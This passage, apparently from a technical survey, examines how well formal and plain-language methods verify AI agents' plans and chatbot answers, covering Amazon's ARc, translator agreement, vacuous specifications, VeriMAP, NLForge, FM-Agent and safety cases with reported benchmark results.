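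| O₂ | Every email that reports an outage has a reply before the office closes at 5 p.m. | ∀m (Outage(m) → ∃r (Reply(r, m) ∧ sent(r) < 17:00)) |

Here m ranges over the customer emails in the inbox at 3 p.m., and r over the messages that the agent sends.

The agent plans to list every email marked high priority and to answer each one by 8 p.m. These subgoals entail O₁, because every such email is listed and answered before midnight. They don't entail O₂. Suppose Dev's online store has been down since noon, and he reports this without marking his email as high priority. The agent can achieve both subgoals without answering him. Even if he had marked it, the agent might have replied at 7 p.m., two hours late.

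Each meaning of "urgent" can go with either deadline, so the instruction has at least four readings. An agent that can't ask the manager could aim for the formula "reply before 5 p.m. to every email that is marked high priority or reports an outage", which entails all four. But this may be impossible if 300 customers have marked their emails high priority.

### From a policy document to rules

An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe Amazon's tool, Automated Reasoning checks (ARc). Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) had published an earlier version under the same title. A business gives ARc a policy document, such as an airline's refund rules, and ARc builds a logical model of it:

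1. A program splits the document into passages.
2. A language model translates each passage into variables and rules in SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers, and describes each variable in plain language. If the output is malformed, the model sees the errors and tries again.
3. A program merges variables from different passages that appear to mean the same thing, then combines the rules.

ARc produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from a 274-page document. Reading them all would be hard work, so ARc offers reviewers several aids. It automatically checks for contradictory rules and unused variables. Reviewers can read the rules in logic or as English sentences, which a program builds from fixed templates to avoid errors a language model could introduce. Reviewers can also write test questions with known answers, or have a solver generate test cases from the rules.

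In a case study of Ryanair's refund policy, checking an answer exposed a contradiction in the model. The policy begins with a general rule against refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and lists exceptions later. ARc had turned both parts into unconditional rules:

- Operated ∧ ¬Travelled → ¬Refund
- DeniedBoarding → Refund

If the airline refuses to board a passenger and the flight leaves, these rules contradict each other. ARc reported the case as impossible and identified both rules. Other problems needed a human decision. For example, the policy offers a refund for delays of at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who flew anyway can claim it.

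The review took several person-hours. Of 44 correct test statements, ARc approved 11 before the review and 20 after it. Of 18 wrong ones, it approved 2 before and none after. The reviewers had run some of the tests while revising the rules, and only about a third were new, so the improvement may be smaller on other questions.

### Three translations of each answer

Once the policy model M is ready, ARc can check a chatbot's answer. Three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises P, such as the customer's circumstances, and a conclusion C. A solver then compares the translations by meaning, so differences in wording don't matter. The confidence in a pair P, C is the share of translations T that meet two conditions:

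- T ⊨ (P → C)
- T ⊭ ¬P

The second condition excludes any translation that entails P → C only because it contradicts P. By default, ARc requires all three translations to agree. If they don't, it reports that the translation is ambiguous and shows two of them, with a situation that satisfies one but not the other. For the email instruction, that situation could be Dev's unanswered email.

If the translations agree, the solver compares the result with the policy:

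| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P |
| Invalid | M, P ⊨ ¬C |
| Valid | M, P ⊨ C |
| Satisfiable | Neither C nor ¬C follows from M and P |

The condition for "valid" is the completeness test, with the policy in place of the domain properties.

An and colleagues illustrate this with a park's admission fees. A senior has $35.40 to spend in the low season, and a chatbot tells her that this isn't enough. With the 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax, admission costs $35.75. But she can buy credits that cost 60 cents and count as a dollar each, although using them cuts her discount to 25%. The solver found that 15 credits bring the total to $35.34, so the chatbot's answer doesn't follow from the rules. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both missed this option and approved the answer.

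Even this verdict depends on how we read "the final expense", the amount the policy taxes. In ARc's model, this is what the visitor spends after using her credits. If the tax applied to the whole $38.13 fee instead, the same purchase would cost $35.94 and exceed her budget.

ARc's logic also has no "for every" or "there is". An and colleagues left these out because policy documents rarely need them in complicated forms. Agents' objectives often do, as in the refund objective and both email formulas.

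### What 99% soundness means

An and colleagues tested ARc on 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 documents. They started from the ConditionalQA dataset and made wrong answers by removing conditions, reversing claims or merging contradictory conditions. The final set had 377 correct pairs and 186 others. They ran each pair three times, for 1,689 decisions, using policy models that nobody had reviewed.

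| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Other answers approved (of 558) | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, all three translations agree | 169 (14.9%) | 10 | 99.4% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 191 (16.9%) | 14 | 99.2% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 (28.0%) | 27 | 98.4% |
| Language-model judge, three unanimous votes | 366 (32.4%) | 30 | 98.2% |

"Soundness" here is the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. An and colleagues acknowledge that a program that approved nothing would score 100%, so they add a second measure, the share of correct answers approved. ARc failed to approve 85% of the correct answers. Of the 179 answers it approved, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18. For the judge, one in 13 approvals was wrong, so ARc makes fewer wrong approvals mostly because it approves fewer answers.

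An and colleagues argue that in regulated businesses a wrong approval is far worse than a refusal, after which the chatbot just revises its answer or a person takes over. On policies from six companies, three rounds of feedback raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%, though the approvals were ARc's own. Ambiguous translations were harder to fix, and only about a quarter led to an approved answer within five rounds. In those cases, changing the policy model worked better than changing the answer.

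### When translators agree on the wrong meaning

Agreement among translators is evidence of faithfulness only if they work independently. Maji (2026) tested this in *When Verification Is Not Agreement* with eligibility rules for clinical trials. One model turned the rules into a Dafny specification, and another wrote code that had to satisfy it. When both received the same list of extracted facts, the code passed on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. When each read the original text, a model and a second copy of itself agreed on only 59.3% of the documents. The strongest pair, GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini, agreed on 34.4%.

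These rates probably exaggerate how often translators disagree, because Maji told one to follow the literal wording and the other to infer implied limits. In the first result, which is more informative, the two models agreed almost every time because someone had already interpreted the text for them. A plan and a specification written by the same model can likewise agree because they share a misreading.

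The most common translation can also be wrong. Acar and Goldweber had a model write ten formulas for an Amazon security rule that requires logging for all "methods" (ways of calling a service) in a configuration. Four formulas required logging only if the configuration had methods, so an empty configuration passed. Three others also required at least one method. Those three were right, because Amazon treats a configuration without logging as a violation.

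Acar and Goldweber therefore rank formulas by strength instead of counting votes. A formula for an objective can be stronger than what the author meant but not weaker, because a weaker one would let bad plans pass. A formula for an assumption can be weaker than what is guaranteed but not stronger.

To choose a formula for an objective, their method starts with the strongest sufficient candidate. A solver finds the situations that the next weaker candidate would newly allow, and a language model judges whether they all satisfy the original sentence. If so, the method moves to the weaker formula. In the email example, dropping outages from the strongest formula would newly allow Dev's email to go unanswered. If the language model wrongly rejects a step, the formula stays stricter than necessary, but only a wrong acceptance can let a bad plan through.

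On 20 Amazon rules for which a model had written conflicting formulas, this method never chose one that was too weak, and it matched an expert's choice 18 times. Choosing the largest group gave a formula that was too weak in five cases. Asking the same judge about each formula as a whole also gave one that was too weak in five cases, and it rejected every candidate in another six. In a test with 152 statements, the first method chose a formula that was too weak at least three times.

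### Well-formed and faithful plans

In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to translate each plan, with its starting situation, actions and goal, into a state-transition system for NuSMV, a model checker. The language model wrote the goal as the temporal formula F goal, which means that the goal is eventually reached. They tested this on a simplified version of PlanBench, a planning benchmark where each plan is known to be valid or invalid.

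| Model | Output NuSMV couldn't process | Accuracy on the rest | Accuracy when the model judged plans directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.6% | 52.1% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

Both models were more accurate without the formal check, and GPT-5 was also three times as fast. Nearly all of GPT-5's mistakes with the model checker were rejections of valid plans.

The second column counts translations that were not well-formed, which a program can detect because it fails to read them. Unfaithful translations are harder to count because even a correct verdict can come from one. If a translation drops half of the goal, a plan that achieves both halves still passes, and the benchmark counts this as a success. Ramani and colleagues found cases where GPT-5's translation passed verification without fully reflecting the plan's intent. The accuracy figures therefore show that at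 least 4% of GPT-5's readable translations were unfaithful, but the true share could be higher. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls specification the bottleneck in verifying agents' plans, though it gives most of its main findings the lowest grade for certainty.

### Finding specifications that are too weak

Many unfaithful formulas are too weak. Under O₁, an automatic "We have received your email" counts as a reply, so an agent could satisfy O₁ without helping anyone. A specification is vacuous if it is so weak that satisfying it guarantees almost nothing.

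Language models often write such specifications. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) examined 14,936 specifications of Java methods, most of them written by language models, that a verifier had accepted. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and only 35.6% both held on most correct runs and rejected most wrong outputs. The share without a postcondition ranged from 3% to 36% across three prompting systems, so better instructions could prevent many of these failures.

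One of their examples is a method that swaps the case of letters and leaves other characters alone. The model's postcondition required only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, so changing "b" to "Q" would pass. The precondition also excluded valid inputs such as "+".

Researchers have developed several ways to find such mistakes:

- **Tests.** A person describes specific situations and decides whether each should count as success. If the formula gives a different result, it is wrong. Leaving Dev's email unanswered should count as a failure, but O₁ allows it. *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers* describes a method in which a language model writes the examples and a solver checks them against the formula. This saves work, but the model may repeat its own misreading. Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in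 *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, avoid that risk by running verified programs on tests from uDebug, a site where competitive programmers share test cases.
- **Mutation.** MutDafny's method for programs also works on outcomes: spoil a correct one and see whether the specification still accepts it. Replacing every reply to a customer with a blank message would expose the weakness in O₁. In *SpecRL* (2026), a language model proposes plausible wrong outputs, and the share that a specification rejects is its score. Spec-Harness gives separate scores for preconditions and postconditions that are too strong or too weak, so a model knows what to change. With this feedback, three coding agents wrote adequate specifications for more tasks.
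- **Translation back into plain language.** Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translate a formula back into plain language, formalize the result again, and use a formal tool to compare the two formulas. If they differ, the method finds the step that went wrong and tries to repair it. But a consistent misreading survives the round trip. O₁ becomes "reply before midnight to every email marked high priority", which leads straight back to O₁. The manager would have to read that sentence to notice the problem.
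- **Questions to the user.** Acar and Goldweber report that Barnaby and colleagues (2026) group candidate programs by how they behave, then write multiple-choice questions that distinguish the groups. For the email instruction, one question could be whether an outage counts as urgent if the customer hasn't marked the email as high priority. This takes a few seconds to answer and requires no logic.

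Questions are probably best for a new instruction, since only the manager can settle what it means. But they only reveal differences among the candidates. If every candidate accepts an automatic acknowledgement as a reply, no question will cover it. Mutation could expose that gap, and a person would then decide whether it matters.

### Objectives with no agreed formula

Nobody can write a formula for "a persuasive report" that every reader would accept. But readers may agree on some conditions that any acceptable report must meet. For example, a report to a company's board might have to match the accounts in every figure, recommend one option and give its cost, and reach the board by Friday.

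Let F be all these conditions together, and O the full objective. If the conditions are necessary, then O ⊨ F, even though nobody can write O. If a solver finds a situation where the subgoals and domain properties hold but F is false, then O is false there too, so the plan doesn't entail the objective. For example, the plan "draft the report, have a colleague edit it, send it on Thursday" fails this check because no subgoal ensures that the figures match the accounts.

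The reverse doesn't hold, because a plan can entail F and still produce a report that persuades no one. Partial formalization can therefore reject a plan with a missing step, but it can't show that a plan is good enough. It's still useful if nobody treats a pass as approval of the whole plan. Soteria's rules are also a partial formalization.

Focusing on F may also lead an agent to neglect the rest of the objective, as AxDafny's models neglected speed. For example, an agent could meet all three conditions with a page of figures and one blunt recommendation.

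A manager can reduce this risk by adding a subgoal that requires human judgment, such as having two experienced colleagues read the draft and find it convincing. The plan then entails the objective only if we assume that the board will react as those colleagues did, which is open to doubt.

The checker should also report which parts of the objective it didn't check. ARc does this for chatbot answers by returning the passages it couldn't translate. For the board report, a similar notice would list "persuasive" as unchecked, and a person would have to judge whether the report is persuasive.

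## Plain-language contracts: NLForge and VeriMAP

If a language model both writes and reads the contracts, nobody has to translate them into logic. The refund agent could use a contract such as "the list includes at least one order from every customer we charged twice", which its manager can read and correct. Plain language can also cover requirements like "persuasive", which partial formalization leaves out. But no solver or proof checker can confirm that plain-language contracts fit together, so every approval is a language model's judgment.

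VeriMAP gives each of an agent's subtasks its own tests. NLForge writes a contract for each function in a program and checks that other functions use it correctly. NLForge comes closer to checking entailment, but it works on programs rather than agents' plans.

### VeriMAP: tests for every subtask

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe VeriMAP, which they first released in 2025. A strong model plans and a cheaper one does the work:

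1. The planner splits the task into a graph of subtasks, where one subtask's output can be another's input. Each input and output has a name and a fixed format.
2. The planner also writes verification functions for each subtask. Some are Python code, which might test that an answer is a number. Others are instructions to a judging model, for instance to make sure that a summary mentions certain terms.
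3. An executor model carries out each subtask without seeing the overall task.
4. A verifier runs all the functions for that subtask. If any of them fails, the executor tries again with feedback, up to a limit of three.
5. If the subtask still fails, the planner writes a new plan and the work starts again, up to a limit of five rounds.
6. Once every subtask has passed, VeriMAP returns the output of the one that the planner marked as final.

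None of these steps checks that the subtasks together achieve the task. Under its instructions, which Xu and colleagues print in full, the planner must write subtasks that are self-contained, manageable and easy to verify, and tests that together ensure that each output meets its own subtask's instruction. The instructions don't include checking whether the subtasks are enough. For the refund task, a planner could write the original two-step plan and test that every listed order shows two charges and has a refund confirmation. An empty list would pass both tests even though Ana gets no refund.

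The nearest thing to a check on the whole is the testing of the final subtask, because the planner knows the full task and can test the answer against it. One competition problem asks for a value of x that never solves this equation, whatever a is:

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0

The executor rearranged the equation into a fraction for a, then looked for values of x that make the denominator zero. It found 2 and −2, but −2 also makes the numerator zero and solves the equation for every a. In a comparison system, a judge with no specific tests approved both values. VeriMAP's planner had written code that substituted each value into the original equation, so the verifier rejected −2 and the executor corrected its answer to 2.

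Such a test checks the result, not the plan, so it works only once the agent has finished. That is fine for a maths problem but may be too late for payments or emails. The test can also be incomplete. The code in this example checks for wrong values but not missing ones, so on its own it would accept an empty list of answers.

### Wrong answers that passed every test

The main experiments used GPT-4.1 as planner and GPT-4o mini as executor. The table gives the share of tasks that each method solved. MultiHopRAG contains questions that require information from several news articles. HumanEval and BigCodeBench-Hard are programming benchmarks. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and Olympiads contains competition problems.

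| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 alone | Plan without tests | Plan with a generic judge | VeriMAP | VeriMAP, first plan only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | 68.4% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 75.4% |
| HumanEval | 90.2% | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% | 91.2% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 36.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% | 31.1% |
| GSM8K | 91.8% | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% | 89.2% |
| Olympiads | 40.8% | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% | 32.0% |

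VeriMAP did far better than the same kind of team without tests. Its advantage over GPT-4.1 alone is less clear, since it solved two more of the 500 problems on Olympiads and three more of the 74 on BigCodeBench-Hard. VeriMAP could also start again with a new plan, and when limited to its first plan, it did worse than GPT-4.1 alone on three of the five benchmarks.

VeriMAP's results also depend on the planner. With o3 as its planner, VeriMAP solved 68.4% of the Olympiads problems, compared with 58.6% for o3 alone. But Claude Sonnet 4 answered 84.4% of the MultiHopRAG questions alone and only 64.6% as VeriMAP's planner. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones might give different results.

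Xu and colleagues also counted how often the tests passed a wrong result. On Olympiads, this happened in 55.4% of cases, apparently as a share of all tasks. VeriMAP got 58.8% of the problems wrong, so about 94% of its wrong answers had passed. The tests for programming tasks were mostly code, and they caught a larger share of wrong results. On BigCodeBench-Hard, roughly 39% of the wrong results passed, though the tests also rejected correct work in 21.6% of tasks.

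An agent that passes every test but gets the answer wrong has completed its subtasks, at least by its own standards, without achieving its objective. The figures don't distinguish failures caused by incomplete plans from those caused by weak tests, and they leave out mistakes that the tests caught and the executor corrected. Still, on hard mathematics, passing its own planner's tests is poor evidence that an agent achieved its objective.

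### NLForge: contracts that callers must respect

*Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (Li and Song, 2026) uses plain-language contracts to look for memory errors in C programs. A C program has to request and release blocks of memory. If it uses a block it has already released, or writes past the end of one, it may crash or let an attacker in. These errors often involve several functions, for example when one releases a block that another still needs.

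NLForge starts with the functions that call no others and works upwards, so each function's contract is ready before NLForge reaches its callers. A language model first writes the contract. The postconditions record what memory the function requests, releases and fills with values, and the preconditions record what its callers must guarantee. Each entry has a few fixed fields and can include a plain English description, for instance that the caller must not already have released the memory at p.

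The model then checks the function's code statement by statement, assuming the function's own preconditions and keeping track of what is true. At each call, it applies Dafny's rule for contracts, using its own judgment instead of a solver. If the function can't ensure a called function's precondition, the requirement passes to the function's own callers.

Unlike VeriMAP, NLForge checks whether the parts fit together before the program runs. Its objective is also easier, because "no memory errors" means the same thing for every program and nobody has to work out what a manager wanted.

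Li and Song compared NLForge with a baseline in which the same model reads the whole program in one prompt, without contracts. The programs come from an international competition for verification tools. Juliet is a collection of small artificial tests, the data-structure programs use lists and arrays, and many of the control-flow programs come from real software. Each cell lists the baseline's number first, then NLForge's.

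| Programs | Model | False alarms | Missed bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 153 → 96 | 0 → 0 |
| | Qwen3.5-27B | 63 → 137 | 44 → 31 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 307 → 183 | 4 → 25 |
| Data structures | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 110 → 206 | 13 → 6 |
| | Qwen3.5-27B | 42 → 139 | 130 → 57 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 176 → 177 | 26 → 65 |
| Control flow | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 → 5 | 5 → 0 |
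| | Qwen3.5-27B | 1 → 1 | 44 → 9 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 → 4 | 35 → 23 |

The Juliet results are preliminary. Li and Song describe those runs as unfinished, and the comparison covers 1,711 of the 1,849 Juliet cases. (One sentence in the paper also defines a "positive" as a program that satisfies the property, which would swap the last two columns, but the scoring formula and the discussion treat a positive as a bug.)

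On Juliet, only Sonnet clearly improved. Qwen missed fewer bugs but raised more false alarms, and Gemini did the reverse. Over the whole table, missed bugs fell from 301 to 216 and false alarms rose from 863 to 948, so the total stayed at 1,164 errors. That may still be an improvement, because the competition penalizes a missed bug twice as heavily as a false alarm. The best evidence for contracts comes from the control-flow programs, where missed bugs fell from 84 to 32 and false alarms fell from 12 to 10.

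Li and Song warn that contracts can amplify errors. If a contract omits a condition or overstates what a function does, every caller's check relies on the mistake, which may carry over into the callers' own contracts. This may have happened to Gemini on the data-structure programs, where it missed more than twice as many bugs with contracts as without them and raised just as many false alarms.

CPAchecker, a conventional verifier and one of the competition's leading tools, was more reliable than NLForge. On the full set of 2,786 cases, CPAchecker gave 2,539 correct verdicts and no wrong ones, leaving 247 cases undecided. NLForge with Sonnet gave 2,428 correct verdicts and 358 wrong ones, all but four of them false alarms. Li and Song accept that NLForge can't replace sound verification. Plain-language contracts are therefore more attractive for objectives that nobody can formalize, but NLForge's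 results don't show how well they work for such objectives.

### Writing a contract from the caller's side

NLForge writes each contract from the function's own code. This is a problem for objectives other than memory safety, because a faulty function can get a contract that describes its fault as correct behaviour. *FM-Agent* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) works in the opposite direction. A model starts with the calling functions and writes contracts for the functions they call, based mainly on what the callers expect.

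One example comes from a C compiler that Anthropic generated with its coding agent, Claude Code. A function in the compiler decides whether a word is a reserved keyword. To save time, it rejects any word whose first character isn't one of 16, so it fails to recognize "nullptr". When Claude Code wrote a contract from this code, the contract included the faulty rejection. A contract based on the function's callers required it to recognize every reserved word, which exposed the bug.

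The same approach would improve the refund plan, because a planner that started from what the later steps need would write the repaired S1.

FM-Agent then has a model work through each function and judge whether what is true at the end implies the required postcondition. If the model's answer is no, FM-Agent tries to construct an input that makes the whole program go wrong, and reports a bug only if it succeeds. Ding and colleagues found 522 new bugs this way, in programs of up to 143,000 lines that their developers had already tested. This check makes the reported bugs trustworthy, but it can't catch the model's wrong approvals, because FM-Agent doesn't test code the model has approved.

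An agent could use a similar filter for plans. A judge that rejects a plan would have to describe a counterexample, and the agent would check whether it could happen. For the hung payment page, the agent could search the shop's records for two charges on one card under different order numbers.

### How reliable the judgments are

GPT-5's nearly perfect verdicts on the simplified PlanBench test suggest that language models judge best when someone has written down everything relevant. In a preliminary test by Ding and colleagues, Claude Code correctly predicted the output of small functions in 438 of 444 cases. But a long argument requires many such judgments. If errors were independent, a chain of 50 at that success rate would be free of mistakes only about half the time.

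In *HoarePrompt*, a model describes a program's state in plain language at successive points, then judges whether the program meets a plain-language requirement. This raised the correlation between the model's verdicts and the truth by 61% compared with asking it to reason step by step.

Judging an agent's plan is harder when the task is less well-defined, as the uninformative ratings of ALFWorld plans showed. People find such judgments hard too. For *VeriLA*, Sung, Kim and Zhang (2025) had three crowd workers judge each of 1,975 subtasks that agents had carried out for GSM8K problems. The workers' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All three gave the same verdict on only 973 subtasks, just under half. These were school maths problems, so agreement about a board report might well be lower.

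Sung and colleagues trained a verifier to predict the human verdicts, partly from scores that GPT-4o gave each output. Its accuracy averaged about 88% over four datasets, but for GSM8K they had kept only the cases with unanimous verdicts. They had also removed invalid plans by hand, including plans with missing links between subtasks or faulty instructions, so the verifier judged only the execution of plans that people had already checked.

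None of these studies measures how often a model detects a missing subgoal in a plan for an open-ended task. Researchers could measure this by taking plans that experts consider complete, deleting a subgoal from half of them, and comparing the model's judgments with those of experts who don't know which plans were changed.

### Deductive and inductive steps in safety cases

Safety engineers have long used plain language to argue that a set of narrow claims together establishes a broader one. In industries such as nuclear power and rail, regulators often require a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The author divides the main claim into narrower claims until evidence, such as test results, can support each one.

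A step in the argument is deductive if the narrower claims guarantee the broader one, and inductive if they only make it more likely. In Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have developed since 2020, authors try to make the steps between claims deductive, often by stating a missing premise as a "side-claim", which has the same role as a domain property. Inductive reasoning then belongs mainly at the bottom of the argument, where evidence supports a claim. Reviewers record doubts as "defeaters", much like obstacles in KAOS, and the authors have to refute each doubt, change the argument or openly accept the remaining risk.

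An agent could record its plan in the same way. For the repaired refund plan, the record might look like this:

| Step in the argument | Kind | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The list covers every affected customer, the agent submits every refund, and submitted refunds arrive, so every affected customer has the money back | Deductive | None about the logic |
| The list includes every case of two equal charges on one card within ten minutes, so it covers every affected customer | Inductive | A customer may have switched cards when the page hung |
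| Past refunds arrived, so these will too | Inductive | A card may have expired |

A solver could check the first step, and people or a judging model could focus on the other two. The doubts also suggest what to check during the run. For example, the agent could ask the bank which refunds bounced.

This format suits objectives that nobody can fully formalize. For the board report, the record would label as inductive the inference that a report which convinced two colleagues will also convince the board. The manager could then decide whether two readers are enough. VeriMAP's judge, by contrast, must score each output 0 or 1, so it can't record that a subtask passed with reservations.

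Recording a doubt doesn't help if nobody acts on it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had left many hazards unresolved, and that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. The doubts a language model lists about its own plan could also go unresolved, so software should stop the agent from taking high-stakes actions until someone has resolved the relevant doubts or accepted the risk.
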